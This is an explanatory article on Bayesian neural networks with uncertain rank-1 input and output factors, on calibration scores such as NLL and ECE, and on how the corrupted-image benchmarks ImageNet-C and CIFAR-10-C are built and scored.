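# Bayesian uncertainty on the input and output factors of neural network layers, and robustness to common image corruptions

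## Corrupted images, uncertain weights and the scores used to judge them

Image classifiers are trained on mostly clear photographs, but in use they also receive photographs taken in fog, in poor light or with a shaking hand. Bayesian neural networks are one proposed way to handle such images. An ordinary network has a single fitted value for each of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), while a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over them, and its predictions can in principle become less confident on images unlike those in its training set. The distribution takes extra memory and computing time. Even its simplest form, a mean and a variance for every weight, doubles the number of parameters. When there is only enough memory or computing time to model uncertainty in part of the network, the designer has to choose which part.

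One method that adds little computation keeps each weight as a single value and puts the uncertainty in factors that scale a layer's inputs and outputs. The input factor, s, is a vector that multiplies the values entering the layer, and the output factor, r, is a vector that multiplies the values the layer computes before its activation function. Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, compared distributions over s, over r and over both, and found little difference on the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted copy of those images, distributions over both factors did best.

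General theory does little to explain why the choice matters on one set of images and hardly at all on the other. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, studied partially stochastic networks, which have point estimates (single fitted values) for some parameters and a distribution over the rest. They proved that a wide enough network needs only as many random biases as its output has dimensions, placed before the last layer, to approximate any continuous conditional distribution. Expressive predictions therefore don't require uncertainty on every weight. The theorem does not establish which parameters should be random, though, and Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, still describe that question as open. Trying every subset of parameters is infeasible because the number of subsets grows exponentially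 with the number of parameters.

### A layer and a shifted input

A layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, usually adds a vector of biases, and passes the result through an activation function. In the last layer of a classifier, that function is normally the softmax, which exponentiates each class's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities that sum to one.

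Take a toy classifier with a single layer, no biases, two pixels as input and two classes, "cat" and "dog":

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score for "cat" is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.7 and the score for "dog" is 1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2. The softmax turns these into 62% for "cat", the correct class. Now suppose haze evens out the two pixels, so that x becomes (0.5, 0.5) while the weights stay the same. The scores become 0.5 and 2.0, and the classifier gives 82% to "dog", although the photograph still shows a cat.

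Testing a network on corrupted images after training it on clean ones is a case of covariate shift. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov et al., 2021) defines this shift by factoring the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Training data follow p_train(x) p(y|x) and test data follow p_test(x) p(y|x), so the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays fixed. A clean test set has no such shift, because its images come from the same source as the training images. The assumption of a fixed relation is close enough for most corruptions, but it is an idealisation for very heavy blur, which may leave too little detail to determine a label.

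*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) is the source of the corrupted test sets ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. It covers everyday corruptions such as grain in low light, blur from a fast-moving camera and JPEG compression artefacts. The paper defines corruption robustness as the average probability of a correct answer across images and corruptions. Adversarial robustness is instead the worst-case accuracy when an attacker tailors a small change to the particular classifier. A method can have high corruption robustness but low adversarial robustness, or the reverse.

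Corrupting an image also differs from showing a classifier an image from outside its classes, such as a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. A foggy photo of a cat still has a correct label, so accuracy remains a meaningful measure.

### Averaging over weights

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, p(w), a distribution that describes which weight values are plausible before any data arrive. A common choice is a bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training set D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after training:

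$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

To classify a new image, the Bayesian recipe runs it through every possible network and averages the predicted probabilities, each weighted by that network's posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

In the toy classifier, suppose the second pixel was dark in nearly all training images, so the data barely constrain the weight from that pixel to "dog". For simplicity, suppose the posterior allows only two values for this weight, 3 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, and fix the other weights. On the clean image, the two resulting networks nearly agree, giving "cat" 62% and 67%. On the hazy image they differ more, giving "dog" 82% if the weight is 3 and 62% if it is 1. The weighted average is 74% for "dog", which is still wrong but less confident than the 82% from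 the more probable network alone.

Averaging can also increase confidence in a mistaken prediction. If the two probabilities were swapped, the more probable network would assign 62% to "dog" and the average would assign it 70%. The effect depends on which alternatives the posterior contains, and these depend on the prior where the training data provide no information.

### Variational inference

Both integrals are intractable for a real network because they run over millions of weights. Variational inference replaces the integration with optimisation. It searches a family of simpler distributions q(w), such as independent bell curves with adjustable means and widths, for the one closest to the posterior. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

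The search cannot minimise that divergence directly, since computing it requires the same intractable integral. As Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, explain, it can maximise a different quantity that equals the negative divergence plus a constant:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. The expected log-likelihood is the score one gets by drawing weights from q, running the training images through the resulting network, and averaging the log-probability of the true labels over many draws. It favours distributions that keep their mass on weights that fit the data. The KL divergence to the prior is a charge for departing from what was plausible beforehand, and it also keeps q from shrinking to a point. For a single weight with a standard normal prior and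 a normal q with mean m and standard deviation σ, the charge is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

With m = 2, this penalty is 2.0 at σ = 1, 2.3 at σ = 0.5 and 3.8 at σ = 0.1. A narrow distribution is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the fit enough to offset its larger penalty. As the data grow, the better fit usually outweighs the penalty, because the log-likelihood is summed over all training images while the penalty is counted only once.

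In variational inference, the true posterior may have a shape that no member of the variational family can match. The objective also generally leads to an underestimate of the posterior's variance, as Blei and colleagues note. A network trained this way is therefore only approximately Bayesian, and it may behave differently on corrupted images than the exact posterior would.

### MAP solutions, deep ensembles and dropout

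The alternative that takes the least computation is to use a single setting of the weights instead of a distribution. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution is the setting with the highest posterior density, which maximises log p(D|w) + log p(w). With a bell-curve prior around zero, the log-prior is a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so ordinary training with weight decay finds roughly this solution. In the toy case, it keeps the value 3 and gives the hazy cat an 82% probability of "dog". In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) combine the two approaches by finding a MAP solution for the many weights and inferring a posterior only for the far fewer multipliers on the units.

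A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several complete networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty. They recommended five networks by default, which means training, storing and running all five.

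Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguish ensemble averaging from Bayesian averaging, though the two look alike. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is the true one and spreads probability only because the data have not yet identified it. An ensemble combines several networks to predict better than any of them does alone, which can help even when no single setting is right. The researchers add that even exact Bayesian averaging comes with no guarantee under a shift in the inputs if the model is wrong.

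Dropout, originally used to reduce overfitting, sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time. It runs the same image through the network T times with different units dropped and averages the T predictions. In the toy classifier, a pass that drops the second pixel of the hazy image gives "cat" a probability of 62%, while a pass that keeps both pixels gives "dog" 82%.

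Dropout multiplies a layer's inputs by a vector of random zeros and ones on each pass, so it is already a random input factor, though one with a very restricted distribution. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process. This Bayesian interpretation is still contested, and Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) warn in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* against using the spread of predictions across passes to measure what the model has not learned.

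### Accuracy, NLL and ECE

All of these methods produce a probability for each class, and comparisons between them usually report three scores. Accuracy is the share of images for which the most probable class is the true one, regardless of how probable that class was.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages the penalty for giving the true label low probability:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

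A lower score is better. Some sources, including *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), define the score as a sum, without dividing by n, so values from test sets of different sizes can't be compared.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, and a calibrated model is right on 80% of the images to which it attaches 80% confidence. To estimate the mismatch, one sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps:

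$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The weight |B_m|/n accounts for differences in bin size. Without it, a bin with a handful of images would count as much as one with thousands (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026).

Here are three invented models and five images. The entries are the probability each model gives to "cat".

| Image | True label | Model A | Model B | Model C |
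|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | cat | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | cat | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | dog | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5 | dog | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Model A classifies four of the five images correctly. Its NLL, with natural logarithms, is (4 × 0.010 + 4.605) / 5 = 0.93. Almost all of that comes from image 5, where the model gave the true label a probability of 0.01. Every prediction has 99% confidence, so all five fall in the same bin and the ECE is |0.80 − 0.99| = 0.19.

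Model C is right on images 1, 2 and 4 with 90% confidence and wrong on the other two with 55% confidence. With five bins of equal width, the bin containing the 90% predictions contributes 3/5 × 0.10 = 0.06 and the one containing the 55% predictions contributes 2/5 × 0.55 = 0.22, for an ECE of 0.28. The model's NLL is (3 × 0.105 + 2 × 0.799) / 5 = 0.38.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
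| Accuracy (higher is better) | **0.80** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| NLL (lower is better) | 0.93 | 0.67 | **0.38** |
| ECE, five bins (lower is better) | 0.19 | **0.00** | 0.28 |

Each model comes first on one score. Model B gives the same answer to every image and gets a perfect ECE because three of the five happen to be cats. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses such a predictor to show that a low ECE need not go with high accuracy. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) attributes the problem to ECE not being a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. NLL is a proper scoring rule, but a single confident mistake can outweigh everything else, as it does for Model A.

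ECE also depends on the number of bins. With two bins instead of five, all of Model C's predictions fall in the upper bin, where accuracy is 0.60 and average confidence is 0.76. Its ECE drops to 0.16, while Model A's stays at 0.19, so Model C now ranks better even though no prediction has changed. ECE values from papers that use different numbers of bins are therefore not safe to compare.

However the predictions are binned, ECE is at least as large as the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, and under corruption that gap can be large. A model with 95% accuracy and 95% average confidence on clean images may fall to 60% accuracy in fog while its average confidence drops only to 90%. Its ECE in fog is then at least 0.30. Ideally, as Ovadia and colleagues describe, predictions would become correspondingly less certain where a shift lowers accuracy.

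## How to build a layer with uncertain input and output factors

A layer with uncertain factors keeps its weight matrix W as a single estimate. In the forward computation it uses a rescaled matrix instead:

$$W' = W \circ (r s^\top)$$

The circle stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. If the layer has n inputs and m outputs, W has m rows and n columns, the input factor s holds n numbers and the output factor r holds m. The product of r and s-transposed is an m × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is r_i s_j. Its rows are all multiples of one another, so it has rank 1. Dusenberry and colleagues named their rank-1 Bayesian networks after this property.

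The layer never has to build W'. Output i is

$$(W'x)_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, r_i\, s_j\, x_j = r_i \sum_j W_{ij}\,(s_j x_j)$$

because r_i is the same for every j and can move outside the sum. Written for all outputs at once, this becomes

$$W'x = \big(W(x \circ s)\big) \circ r$$

The layer scales its inputs by s, applies the unchanged W, and scales the results by r.

Take the cat-and-dog classifier again, with the hazy image x = (0.5, 0.5), and suppose one random draw gives s = (1.1, 0.8) and r = (0.9, 1.2). Building the matrix first gives

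$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.72 \\ 1.32 & 0.96 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.98 & -0.72 \\ 1.32 & 2.88 \end{pmatrix}$$

and W'x = (0.63, 2.10). The other route scales the input to (0.55, 0.40), multiplies by W to get (0.70, 1.75), and scales by r to get (0.63, 2.10) again. The softmax turns these scores into 81% for "dog". A second draw, s = (1.2, 0.7) and r = (1.1, 0.9), gives 63%. The prediction is the average over draws, 72% for these two.

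### A separate draw for every image

Networks process images in mini-batches, and the second route lets each image in a mini-batch have its own factors. Put B images in the rows of a matrix X, their input factors in the rows of S and their output factors in the rows of R. The layer then computes

$$Y = \phi\big(((X \circ S)\,W^\top) \circ R\big)$$

where φ is the activation function. There is still only one matrix multiplication. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs and a batch of 128 images, the factors come to about 131,000 numbers, whereas 128 separate weight matrices would hold 33.6 million.

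Separate draws also make training less noisy. If all the images shared one draw, an unlucky draw would push all their gradients in the same direction, and a larger batch would not average the error away.

Before the Bayesian version, *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) used the identity to train K networks that share W, each with its own trainable pair of factors and no distribution around them. During training, it splits the mini-batch into K parts and gives one to each member. At test time, it repeats the batch K times, so that every member classifies every image in one forward pass, and averages the predictions.

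With a split batch, each member gets only 1/K of the images at each step. Wen and colleagues recommend a larger batch to compensate, which adds little time on hardware with spare capacity. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, describe repeating every training image K times instead, so that each member trains on every image in the batch, but this slows training.

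Row order matters in code because the layers in TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.layers.batch_ensemble* give the first block of rows to the first member, the next block to the second, and so on. Repeating the whole batch K times fits this layout. If each image is instead repeated K times in a row, it will usually reach only one member, and the code will raise no error. A batch size divisible by K is safer because any leftover rows reuse factors from the start of the list. With eight images and three members, for example, the first member processes four images and the others two each.

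A convolutional layer has one factor per channel. The layer slides a kernel across the image, and the kernel has a small grid of weights for each pair of input and output channels. Because convolution is linear, multiplying a whole input channel by s_j has the same effect as multiplying every kernel weight that reads from that channel. The output factor r_i likewise scales one entire output map. A separate factor for every pixel would not be equivalent to scaling the kernel weights, since the kernel would have to change from one position to the next.

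The bias can be added before or after the output factor r. TorchUncertainty adds it after, so r scales only the weighted sum. Trinh and colleagues add it before, which makes the bias uncertain too, so a unit's output is noisy even when its weighted sum is zero. If each member has its own bias and fixed factors, training can compensate for the difference by adjusting the bias, but with a shared bias and random factors, the two layers are different models.

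### The training loss

Dusenberry and colleagues fit the factors by variational inference, together with W. Their loss, to be minimised, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(r)q(s)}\big[\log p(D \mid W, r, s)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,p(r)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big) - \log p(W)$$

The first three terms are the negative of the evidence lower bound from the previous section, with the factors in place of the weights. The last term comes from a normal prior on W and is the usual weight decay, or L2 penalty.

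With a normal q, each training step draws standard normal noise ε for every factor and every image and sets s = m + σε, where m and σ are the trainable mean and standard deviation. It draws r the same way. The network then computes the log-probability of the true labels, and the code adds the penalties. Because each draw is an explicit function of m and σ, ordinary backpropagation gives gradients for both, as well as for W.

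The log-likelihood is a sum over all N training images. Most code averages the log-likelihood over a mini-batch, so the code must also divide the KL terms by N. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, omitting this division makes the KL penalty 50,000 times too strong and pulls the factors back to their prior.

The priors on the factors also resolve an ambiguity of scale, since halving W and doubling s leaves the layer's output unchanged. With a penalty on W alone, training could keep lowering the loss by shrinking the weights and enlarging the factors. A prior centred on 1 discourages this by penalizing factors far from 1.

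### Priors on the factors and on the weights

The usual prior for a factor is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation about 0.1. At the mean the layer is an ordinary layer. For a factor whose approximate posterior is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, the KL penalty is

$$\ln\frac{0.1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (m-1)^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

A prior on r and s implies a prior on the effective weights W_ij r_i s_j. Before training, W_ij has a normal prior centered on zero, so for given factors the effective weight is also normal, with a standard deviation proportional to |r_i s_j|. Because the factors also vary, the prior is hierarchical, with the factors setting the scale of each effective weight's distribution. All weights from input j share s_j, and all weights to output i share r_i. An r_i near zero therefore brings all of row i close to zero, and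 an s_j near zero does the same to column j.

Once W has a fitted value, the factors r and s determine how the remaining uncertainty is distributed. If r and s are independent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, their product has a standard deviation of about 0.14. An effective weight with mean 3 then has a standard deviation of 0.43, and one with mean zero has no uncertainty. Two positive weights in the same row or column have a correlation of about 0.5, while weights that share neither are uncorrelated. An ordinary variational network with independent weights has no such correlations.

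Dusenberry and colleagues also tried Cauchy distributions, which have a similar peak but much heavier tails. If the width is 0.1, a factor of 1.5 is five widths from the centre. At that point the log-density is 12.5 below its peak for the normal prior, but only 3.3 below for the Cauchy prior. A Cauchy prior thus allows a few factors to be far from 1 while still keeping most of them close. Pairing a Cauchy posterior with a normal prior makes the KL term infinite, because the Cauchy distribution has no finite variance.

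Earlier hierarchical priors often used positive scales, for example from a half-Cauchy distribution, which can shrink or stretch a weight but never change its sign. Rank-1 factors can be any real number, so they can also change the sign. This is very unlikely under the normal prior above, since zero lies ten standard deviations below the mean, but a Cauchy prior with the same centre and width puts about 3% of its probability below zero.

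### Mixtures and the choice of likelihood

A single normal distribution describes uncertainty around one setting of the factors. To cover several settings, q can be a mixture of K components, each with its own means and standard deviations for r and s. All components share W. If every standard deviation shrinks to zero and the KL terms disappear, the result is BatchEnsemble.

The KL divergence of a mixture of K normals has no closed form, but the average of the components' divergences is a convenient substitute. This average is never below the exact value. If a single choice of component sets all the factors in the network, the average exceeds the exact value by at most ln K, or 1.4 for K = 4, which is usually far smaller than the total penalty for a layer with a thousand factors.

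The likelihood term involves a more consequential choice. Write p_k for the probability that component k gives to the true label of an image. The loss can use either of these:

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k$$

The mixture log-likelihood, on the left, is the log of the probability that the averaged prediction gives to the label. By Jensen's inequality, it is at least as large as the average of the per-component log-likelihoods, on the right, so it gives a tighter bound on the evidence. Dusenberry and colleagues nevertheless found that the average generalised better.

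The gradients may explain this. Suppose one component gives the true label 90% and another gives it 10%. The mixture log-likelihood is −0.69, and the average of the two log-likelihoods is −1.20. The gradient of the mixture objective weights each component's log-probability in proportion to p_k, so the good component gets 90% of the weight and the bad one 10%. The average gives each of them 50%. Under the mixture objective, a component can therefore stay poor on many training images as long as another one fits them. At test time all the components have equal weight, so the poor ones can make the combined prediction worse. A tighter bound on the evidence does not by itself guarantee better predictions on new images, because the evidence is computed on the training data.

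The same choice comes up in non-Bayesian networks. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) train their networks on the average per-member negative log-likelihood and average the members' probabilities only at prediction time. Each member's factors then get gradients only from that member's loss, while the shared weights get gradients from every member's loss.

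### Starting values, annealing and exempt layers

A mixture has two kinds of spread at the start of training: the width σ of each component and the scatter of the K means around 1. They are easy to confuse because papers report similar values for both.

For the width, Dusenberry and colleagues convert a dropout rate p into a standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The formula matches the noise of ordinary dropout. Dropout multiplies a unit by zero with probability p and by 1/(1 − p) otherwise, so the noise has a mean of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p). The last column of the table below gives the KL penalty for one factor with mean 1, under the normal prior with standard deviation 0.1.

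| Dropout rate p | Initial σ | KL penalty per factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 3.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.655 | 19.05 |

The recipe starts σ near zero, as in the first row, so early training closely resembles that of an ordinary network. The prior then pushes σ up towards 0.1, while in the other two rows it pushes σ down. Trinh and colleagues warn that a wide start also slows convergence because it makes the gradients very noisy. A later section covers how much spread the factors should have after training.

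KL annealing reduces the prior's influence while W still fits the data poorly. The code multiplies the KL terms by a coefficient that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first two thirds of training and then stays at 1. In a 300-epoch run (300 passes through the training set), the coefficient is 0.5 at epoch 100 and reaches 1 at epoch 200. Training optimises the actual bound only in the last third, so stopping a run early leaves the factors less regularised than the stated prior implies.

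The initial means need to differ between components, since components that start out identical have the same expected gradients. TorchUncertainty draws each factor from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares this with a standard deviation of 0.1 and with random signs, where every factor starts at 1 or −1. These initializations are for BatchEnsemble, which has no KL penalty. Under the prior above, each mean of −1 adds 200 to the penalty. A Bayesian version with random signs should therefore centre the prior on the same signs or use a much wider one.

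Biases usually remain point estimates, and normalisation layers have no weight matrix for the factors to rescale. Designers can choose to exempt other layers too, but Trinh and colleagues favour factors throughout the network, because activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, can weaken noise that enters only at the first layer. For a colour image, the first layer's input factor has three entries, one each for red, green and blue. The last layer's output factor multiplies the class scores directly, so it changes a prediction's confidence even when the features are undisturbed.

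Batch normalisation rescales every channel to a standard mean and spread across the mini-batch. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* gives each BatchEnsemble member its own normalisation layers, following earlier advice. If such a layer directly follows a convolution, it cancels a fixed output factor except for its sign, and the layer's own trainable scale replaces the factor. It does not cancel factors drawn separately for each image, because these vary within the batch. A comparison of input and output factors should therefore state where the normalisation is placed.

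### Parameter counts

The factors add m + n parameters per component, or twice that if each factor has a mean and a standard deviation. The table compares these additions for two layers with 512 input and 512 output channels, excluding biases and normalisation. The dense layer has 262,144 weights, and the 3 × 3 convolution has 2,359,296.

| Method | Added to the dense layer | Added to the convolution |
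|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance for every weight | 262,144 (100%) | 2,359,296 (100%) |
| BatchEnsemble, K = 4 | 4,096 (1.6%) | 4,096 (0.17%) |
| Rank-1 normal mixture, K = 4 | 8,192 (3.1%) | 8,192 (0.35%) |
| Deep ensemble of four | 786,432 (300%) | 7,077,888 (300%) |

The factors add proportionally more parameters to narrow layers. A 3 × 3 convolution from 16 channels to 16 has 2,304 weights, and four pairs of fixed factors add 128 numbers, or 5.6%. For a whole ResNet-32, a small image classifier, Wen and colleagues report 10% more parameters with four members.

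Computing time doesn't fall in proportion, because a prediction that averages J draws from each of K components still needs K × J evaluations of the network for every image. These evaluations can share a forward pass if the hardware has enough memory, but sharing doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

### What rank-1 noise can express

With so few random numbers, the layer can represent only some kinds of uncertainty about W. Suppose s has mean 1 and covariance matrix Σ, and r is fixed at 1. The covariance of two effective weights is then

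$$\mathrm{Cov}(W'_{ij},\, W'_{kl}) = W_{ij}\, W_{kl}\, \Sigma_{jl}$$

Theorem 1 of Dusenberry and colleagues applies to a fully connected network of any width and depth, at a local minimum, whose full weight matrices are randomly perturbed. The perturbation's covariance must have a multiplicative form like the one above, with the fitted weights multiplying a smaller covariance matrix. Noise on the factors with that smaller covariance then gives the network's score function the same variance around the minimum as the full perturbation does. For perturbations of this kind, modelling the whole matrix therefore has no local advantage over modelling a vector.

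The theorem depends largely on its assumption that the posterior has the multiplicative form. In the previous section's example, the weight from the second pixel to "dog" could be 3 or 1 while the others stayed fixed, and no pair of input and output factors can produce that change. An input factor of 1/3 on the second pixel turns the 3 into 1, but it also turns the −1 in the same column into −1/3. An output factor that restored the −1 would also triple the weight of 2 in the same row. The theorem does not show that real posteriors have this form, and it does not cover convolutions or uncertainty that spans several distant minima.

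Swiatkowski, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of Bayesian network with an independent normal distribution on every weight, and found that the fitted standard deviations had a strong low-rank structure. A compact description of how uncertain each weight is may therefore lose little. This is indirect evidence about the shape of real posteriors. It makes the multiplicative assumption more plausible but doesn't establish it, because the result concerns the sizes of independent errors, while rank-1 factors also force the errors in a row or column to move together.

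Mixtures are meant to cover several minima, but the evidence that they do is less encouraging. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the weights BatchEnsemble's members can reach form a set of measure zero among those available to separately trained networks, as a line does within a plane. Any family with fewer free parameters has this property, including useful ones, so the proof alone is a weak objection. Their experiment is stronger evidence. Four members of a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ended up with almost parallel weight vectors and almost never disagreed, whereas separately trained networks differed clearly on both measures. The members had fixed factors and the network was small, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a Bayesian mixture on photographs. It does show that a mixture's K components may behave like one, and measuring how often they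 disagree is a check that takes little computation.

### Letters in papers and code

The letters for the input and output factors conflict across papers, so anyone comparing them has to check which letter means which. Dusenberry and colleagues write r for the output side and s for the input side, but they call both vectors r in one sentence and name them alpha and gamma in their code. *BatchEnsemble layers*, the documentation for the DeepUncertainty package, equates alpha with BatchEnsemble's R and gamma with its S, which would make alpha the input factor. The probly library also follows BatchEnsemble's letters.

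| Source | Input factor | Output factor |
|---|---|---|
| Dusenberry and colleagues | s | r |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | s | r |
| Wen and colleagues | r | s |
| Blørstad and colleagues | r | s |
| TorchUncertainty | r | s |
| probly | r | s |
| Trinh and colleagues | z | s |

The formula W ∘ (r sᵀ) doesn't show which vector is the input factor, because papers use it with either convention. Wen and colleagues store W with inputs as rows and transpose it before use, which puts r on the input side. The reliable way to identify the input factor is to create a layer with, say, 20 inputs and 30 outputs and check which vector has 20 entries. In a 512 × 512 layer both vectors have the same length, so code with the factors swapped runs without an error and the results are attributed to the wrong side.

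## How to build and score a corrupted test set

Comparing input factors with output factors requires testing every network on the same corrupted images, none of them used in training. The usual choice is ImageNet-C or one of the smaller sets modelled on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by using a program to apply 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph therefore has 75 corrupted versions, all with the original label.

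| Group | Types in the test set | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Where possible, the program also varies a corruption between images at the same severity, for example by generating a different fog cloud for each image.

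Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image has some compression in addition to its named corruption. In the benchmark's README (copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms), they strongly prefer these files to corruptions computed in memory, so that every evaluation uses identical images.

Their protocol discourages training on the 15 test types, and researchers who do so should state it. Training on other distortions is allowed, including uniform noise and the usual cropping and mirroring. The four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are for tuning, such as choosing the width of the prior on the factors. Choosing the width by the score on the 15 test types would fit the network to the test, even if the network was trained only on clean images.

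### Three corruptions in detail

The settings below come from yamle, a Python library with an adapted copy of the original code.

For **Gaussian noise**, divide the pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Add an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each pixel in each colour channel. Clip the results to that range and multiply by 255.

**Fog** needs a random cloud, which the diamond-square algorithm produces:

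1. Take an empty square grid whose side is a power of two and whose edges wrap round. Set its corner to 0 and a roughness w to 100.
2. Give the centre of each square the mean of its four corners plus a random number between −w² and w².
3. Give the midpoint of each side the mean of its four nearest filled neighbours plus a random number from the same range.
4. Halve the size of the squares, divide w by a decay rate d, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every cell has a value. Rescale the finished cloud F to run from 0 to 1.

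If x is the image scaled to between 0 and 1, m its largest value and c the strength of the fog, the foggy image is

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\left((x + cF)\,\frac{m}{m+c}\right)$$

If an image contains pure white, m is 1 and the original makes up 1/(1 + c) of the blend, which is 40% at the mildest ImageNet setting and 25% at the strongest. A 224-pixel image needs a 256-pixel cloud cropped to size. The yamle code instead generates the cloud at the image's own width, so its fog function stops with an error on 224-pixel images.

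**Pixelation** shrinks the image to a fraction f of its width and height, averaging the pixels that merge, then enlarges it to the original size without smoothing. The strongest setting shrinks an image 224 pixels wide to 56 pixels before enlarging it.

| Setting | Images | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ | ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Noise, σ | CIFAR | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
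| Fog strength, c | ImageNet | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog decay rate, d | ImageNet | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Fog strength, c | CIFAR | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fog decay rate, d | CIFAR | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Pixelation, f | ImageNet | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Pixelation, f | CIFAR | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

### CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and MNIST-C

CIFAR-10-C applies the same types of corruption to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100-C does the same for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These images are only 32 pixels wide and have less detail to lose, so the settings are milder than for ImageNet. For example, the strongest CIFAR fog has the same c as the mildest ImageNet fog. Severity 5 therefore doesn't mean the same amount of damage on CIFAR as on ImageNet.

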